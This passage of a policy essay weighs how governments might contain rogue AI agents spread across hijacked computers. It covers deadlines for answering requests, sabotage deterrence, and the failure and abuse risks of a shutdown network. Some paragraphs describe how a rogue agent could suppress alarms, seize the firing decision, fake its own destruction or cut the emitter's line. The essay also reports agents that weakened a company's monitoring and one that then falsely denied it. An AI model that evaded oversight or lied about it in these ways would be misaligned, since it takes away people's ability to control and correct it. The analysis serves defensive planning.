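Governments could also agree on a deadline for answering requests. In 2004 the United States and Liberia signed an agreement on ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If the United States asks to board a Liberian ship and hears nothing for two hours, it may take the silence as consent. A similar arrangement for hijacked computers would leave each country free to refuse, but an agent couldn't keep spreading just because a request went unanswered. At first it could cover only deletion and disconnection, where a mistake does limited harm.

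All this depends on governments talking to one another. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel is needed, since players in RAND's exercise who learned that a rogue agent was responsible wanted to contact Beijing at once. However, it gives neither side the right to shut anything down, and it works only if both sides answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would test the channel before a serious one occurs.

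### Sabotage as the alternative

If governments can't agree, they may threaten one another instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no state can safely let a rival build a superintelligence first, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems to be getting close, and the threat of sabotage to deter any state from openly racing for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

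They describe a series of escalating responses. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think the means of sabotage already exist and that states need no treaty to use them.

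The argument for deterrence by sabotage is serious because it relies on self-interest, whereas treaties need trust. But progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch, so a state might attack too early because of a rumour, or miss the decisive step because it was a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. Sabotage also fails if the rival has copied the model's weights to another site.

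A state would have a weak legal case for attacking AI infrastructure in another country. Spying is mostly a matter for the law of the country spied on, but an attack on a power station would breach that country's sovereignty, and bombing a data centre would be a use of force before any armed attack had occurred. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 to stop a future weapon, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike unanimously. The strike also pushed Iraq into a larger secret programme.

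Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus mainly on AI that governments build on purpose. Once an agent has escaped to thousands of hijacked computers in many countries, threatening the government of the country where it started achieves little, because that government may be trying to stop it too. The threat could also make an outbreak worse. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to shield its data centres, hide some of them and keep quiet when an agent gets loose, since an admission might invite an attack.

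## How the protective network could be seized or abused

A network that can shut down other people's computers would be dangerous even if its monitors were accurate and its orders lawful. A mistake could affect every part of it at once. An attacker or a rogue agent could send it false alarms or take control of it. A government could use it against opponents, and another country could see it as a weapon.

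### An accident across the whole network

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that it was trying to protect. Its customers run a program that watches for intruders, and CrowdStrike updates the program several times a day with files describing new methods of attack. One of these files, about a new way hackers were controlling hijacked computers, caused the crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024), it released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later. The agent in the worked example, growing by 70 per cent a day from a single machine, would need a month to reach as many computers.

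Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. It still caused widespread disruption because many of those computers belonged to companies that run critical services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and emergency phone lines failed in several US states.

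CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that made the program check 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Testers had missed this because their test files accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never had to look there. When the new file made it look, it tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Because the program runs inside the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike sent out such files by a fast route so that it could respond to new threats "at operational speed", and it did not try them on a small group of customers first. It has since started to release them in stages and lets customers choose when to take them.

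A network against rogue agents would also need a fast update route, since its monitors would have to recognize an agent's new tricks within hours. It would therefore be open to the same kind of accident. CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers by deleting one file, and ten days later about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again. The results would be worse if the monitors controlled emitters, because deleting a file cannot repair a burned-out chip. Computers running Linux or macOS did not crash in the CrowdStrike accident, which is a good reason to buy monitors from several makers.

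### Forged alarms and stolen triggers

In August 2023 somebody sent false emergency-stop signals over the radio system of the Polish railways. On 29 August, 25 passenger trains in four provinces stopped, with an average delay of seven minutes, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. Two days earlier, police had arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, over similar signals, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

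The false alarms in Poland did little harm because the stopped trains could start again. In December 2017, however, a man in Los Angeles phoned the police in Wichita, Kansas, with an invented story about a shooting and hostages at a house there. Officers who went to the house killed Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no connection to the caller. A forged alarm would be a nuisance if a protective network only disconnected computers, but if the network destroyed them, anyone who could forge an alarm could choose which computers to destroy.

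An attacker who controls a protective network's trigger doesn't need to forge shutdown commands. On 11 March 2026, hackers broke into Stryker, a Michigan company that makes surgical tools and hospital beds. They took over an administrator's account and used it to create a more powerful one. Between 1 and 4 a.m. Michigan time, they used the company's own device-management tool to erase nearly 80,000 devices, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. Companies use this tool to wipe lost or stolen laptops. The hackers needed no malware, so antivirus programs had none to find. Days later, hospitals still had to place their orders by hand.

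An employee quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026) said that people who used their personal phones for Stryker email also lost everything on them. The hackers, who call themselves Handala, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, but the lower figure comes from someone familiar with the incident and is more believable.

A rogue agent would have reasons to attack the network itself. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested that it might suppress the alarm until the emitters could no longer stop it, disable some of them, or take over the decision to fire. It could also falsely report that emitters had fired, so that responders would think it was gone. Agents have already interfered with monitoring in a small way. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring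 during routine coding work and one then wrongly denied it.

The engineer who proposed the network of simple sensors gave a rule of thumb that defenders should assume an attacker who can physically reach a machine controls it. The engineer would therefore keep the important computers in a guarded building with badges and locked doors. Such security is practical for one building but not for 480,000 rooftop emitters, the number needed to cover the world's towns even if walls gave targets no protection.

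### Governments and their opponents

Governments that can cut people off from the internet do it often. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The total includes blocks on single services such as WhatsApp, so not all 313 were full blackouts. They linked 125 of the shutdowns to armed conflict and 64 to protests, and 70 coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns.

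In January 2025 soldiers cut phone and internet services in Tamu, a township in Myanmar, while the air force was bombing towns nearby. An aid worker there said people had learned to run for shelter as soon as their phones lost signal. When people elsewhere turned to satellite internet, the authorities cut that too. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 cuts to satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024.

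A government that wants to silence opponents could claim they are running a rogue agent. This excuse would be harder to check than an election or school exams, because outsiders can't easily see what is running on an opposition newspaper's computers. The accusation would also sound plausible, since the newspaper probably does use AI agents.

Someone abusing the network might prefer a blackout to the emitters, because a blackout silences a whole city without leaving wreckage for journalists to photograph. The monitors are a bigger temptation because they would be useful every day. A system that can find a rogue agent on any computer in the country can also find a banned book or a list of party members, and a government could secretly start using it that way.

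### A defence that looks like a weapon

In 2016 the United States opened a missile defense base in Romania. Russia has long objected that the launchers there could also fire cruise missiles at Russia. American officials reply that the base lacks the equipment to do so, but Russia can't check this from outside. In August 2019, about two weeks after the end of a treaty that banned such missiles on land, the United States launched one from the same type of launcher at a test site in California.

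Emitters would be even harder to explain to neighbouring countries, because the equipment that burns out a hijacked server also burns out a radar. An emitter as strong as the Jolt simulator could destroy unshielded electronics a kilometre away, so a country that put one in a border town would threaten its neighbour, whatever it intended. The neighbour might respond with emitters of its own. It might also plan to destroy the first country's emitters at the start of a crisis, which would give both sides a reason to strike early.

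If some countries designed the emitters and others installed them, as Critch suggested, the buyers would wonder whether the designers had kept a hidden way to fire them. China raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips in 2025, even though those chips, unlike the emitters, can't damage nearby equipment.

States already disrupt each other's communications. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 18 shutdowns in 2025 that came from outside the affected country or territory, mostly in places at war or under occupation. When Cameroon cut its connections, people in the neighbouring Central African Republic also lost service, which Cameroon's government may not have wanted.

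### Who would watch every computer?

Electromagnetic emitters can't stop a rogue agent unless their operators know where it is running, so someone has to monitor computers worldwide. An agent could move to any country that refused this monitoring. The operators would then have to either accept a gap in the network or force that country to join.

Yudkowsky thought Critch had hidden this part of the plan. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, and the violence it would use against countries that didn't want their computers monitored. He also asked whether it would use AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He thought nobody could tell whether the network was milder than "burn all GPUs" until Critch spelled this out.

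Another commenter interpreted the disagreement between Critch and Yudkowsky using the Overton window, the range of policies that people can openly support without seeming extreme. On this reading, Critch believed that steps entirely within the window could make the world safe, and Yudkowsky replied that the immune system is not an example of this.

Yudkowsky is right about the network Critch described, which covers the whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets. But containing an agent doesn't require every country to take part, and each member of a coalition could watch far fewer computers than that network would. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, thinks a universal switch is "near impossible" today, and tells companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. Gaps in coverage matter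 far more for Yudkowsky's concern, since one laboratory in an unwatched country could build the AGI he fears.

The network would be milder than burning GPUs in that it would leave nearly all the world's computers working, and a government could join it without losing its AI industry. But the people in charge of the emitters would have power over everyone's computers for as long as the network existed, whereas burning GPUs would be a one-time act.

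Critch makes a good case for having many institutions build the network in pieces, but there is much less in it about who could misuse the network afterwards.

### Does dispersing control help?

Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each year of taking control of any given institution's emitters. If one institution runs them all, that is also the chance that an attacker gets the whole network. If 50 institutions each run a fiftieth, and the outcomes of attacks on them are independent, the chance that an attacker takes over at least one is about 64 per cent. On average, the attacker ends up with 2 per cent of the emitters in both cases, but dividing them among 50 institutions cuts the chance of losing more than a tenth in one year from one in 50 to about one in 2,000.

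Dispersal therefore replaces a small risk of catastrophe with a high risk of a local incident. That is worthwhile for emitters, provided that each institution can fire only its own. If any of the 50 could fire the whole network, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 2 per cent to 64 per cent. Such an arrangement is tempting because an agent can cross borders quickly.

The calculation also assumes that the institutions fail independently. In July 2024, computers at thousands of separate companies crashed together because the companies had bought the same program. Fifty governments that bought emitters from one supplier would also risk failing together.

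Attackers can also come from inside a country. All but 18 of the 313 internet shutdowns in 2025 came from inside the affected country. Dividing the emitters among governments keeps any one government from using them to rule the world, but it doesn't protect citizens from a government that wants to use its share at home. Those citizens would need courts, a free press and limits built into the equipment.

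### Safeguards and the time they take

Nuclear weapon designers speak of the "always/never" problem. The weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise, and most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

The usual way to guard a trigger is to require several people to agree. A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone could wipe devices or change permissions. Requiring approval for permission changes matters as much as requiring it for wipes, because the hackers had created their own administrator account and could otherwise have created another to approve their orders.

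The table compares three rules for a network with five keyholders. It assumes that attackers have a 2 per cent chance of controlling each keyholder, that each keyholder has an 80 per cent chance of answering a call within 15 minutes, and that the five are independent.

| Keyholders who must agree | Attackers can fire it | Attackers can block it | Enough keyholders answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
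| Any one | 9.6% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Any three | 0.008% | 0.008% | 94% |
| All five | almost 0% | 9.6% | 33% |

Requiring all five keyholders to approve an action protects best against misuse, but a rogue agent could then block the network by compromising only one of them. Requiring any three of the five is a much better rule. The keyholders should work for different organisations and use different login systems, or an attacker who compromises one may be able to compromise the rest.

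The method used against Stryker would not work on a network without any remote trigger, because someone would have to go to each site and turn a key. A local official could also refuse an unlawful order from the capital. However, people would either need time to travel to the sites or have to be posted there. Keeping one post occupied day and night takes about five full-time people, so keeping two people on duty at each of 500 large data centres would take a staff of 5,000, which governments could afford. Keeping one guard at each of the 480,000 emitters in towns would take 2.4 million. Local officials could still abuse their control of the devices, as the arrest of the Polish police officer suggests.

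Human review can catch a forged alarm if the reviewer has evidence that didn't come through the network, such as a phone call to the owner of the suspect computer. That may take an hour at night. The delay does less harm if the response starts with a reversible step such as disconnecting the computer, because a disconnected agent can't spread while the reviewer makes the call. Stryker's tool could have locked devices at once and wiped them only a day later. Thieves would have an extra day to work on a stolen laptop, but that risk seems acceptable.

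Keeping a public log takes no time if the network records every order automatically and publishes it later. Publishing immediately would tell an agent what the defenders knew, but there would rarely be a reason to wait more than a month. A log would make it harder for governments to keep shutdowns quiet, as they did with two thirds of those during protests. They might still switch the log off, but the gap would be suspicious.

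Drills make the real response faster, but they can go wrong. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It then began requiring two people to send any alert.

Expiry dates help keep powers from outlasting their purpose. Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 of the internet shutdowns in 2025 were still going on in 2026. A shutdown order could lapse after a day unless the keyholders renewed it, and the network itself could lapse after five years unless each country's parliament voted to keep it. But an order could expire in the middle of an outbreak if the keyholders can't reach one another, perhaps because their own side has disconnected the network.

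#### What a wait costs

Staged releases, which CrowdStrike has adopted, limit the damage from a mistake but give a rogue agent more time to spread. Suppose an agent is on 10,000 machines and growing by 70 per cent a day. Defenders write a description of it and want 10 million computers to shut down if they find a match. If the description mistakenly also fits an ordinary program that every computer has, sending it to all of them at once shuts down all 10 million. Trying it on 1 per cent of them first shuts down 100,000, but the agent keeps growing during the trial.

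The last column assumes that a wrongful shutdown is exactly as bad as a newly infected machine and that the wait is long enough to reveal the mistake.

| Wait after the first 1 per cent | Extra machines the agent takes | Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | about 450 | 1 in 22,000 |
| One day | 7,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Three days | about 39,000 | 1 in 250 |

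A two-hour wait is clearly worth it here, and it would have caught a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers almost immediately. Longer waits catch subtler mistakes but give the agent more time to spread. If the agent already had a million machines, a day's wait would let it take another 700,000, and would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above about 1 in 14. No single waiting time suits both situations, and the defenders have to choose one when they know least about how far the agent has spread.

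### When the shutdown system breaks down

Engineers also have to decide whether a computer should stop (fail "off") or keep running (fail "on") if it loses contact with the system that can shut it down.

A hospital's ventilators and patient monitors should keep running if they lose the signal. The cause is far more likely to be a broken cable than a rogue agent, and an hour without ventilators could kill people. The hospital's connection to the outside world can shut off when the signal is lost, as long as the staff have prepared to work without it.

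An AI data centre should normally fail off, meaning that it shuts down if it loses the line that carries shutdown orders. Otherwise, an agent that controlled the site could escape a shutdown by cutting that line. An hour's interruption would cost the example site with 50,000 chips about $150,000 in lost rent. However, a hostile state could stop a country's AI industry by cutting the lines to its data centres. A grace period of an hour would let engineers repair an ordinary fault, but it would also let a rogue agent keep running for that hour.

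The two choices conflict when the hospital depends on the data centre. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. A hospital that sends its scans to a distant model would lose that help even if its own machines kept running. It could keep a smaller model on its own computers. The data centre could also keep a few narrow services running, such as one that reads scans and has no tools to do anything else.

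The safest design for a data centre is a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it loses contact, so an agent that cut the breaker's line would shut itself down. Electromagnetic emitters can't work this way. If an emitter fired whenever it lost contact, a storm that brought down a cable could destroy every computer on the block. The emitter therefore has to do nothing until an order arrives, which means an agent could protect itself by cutting the emitter's line.
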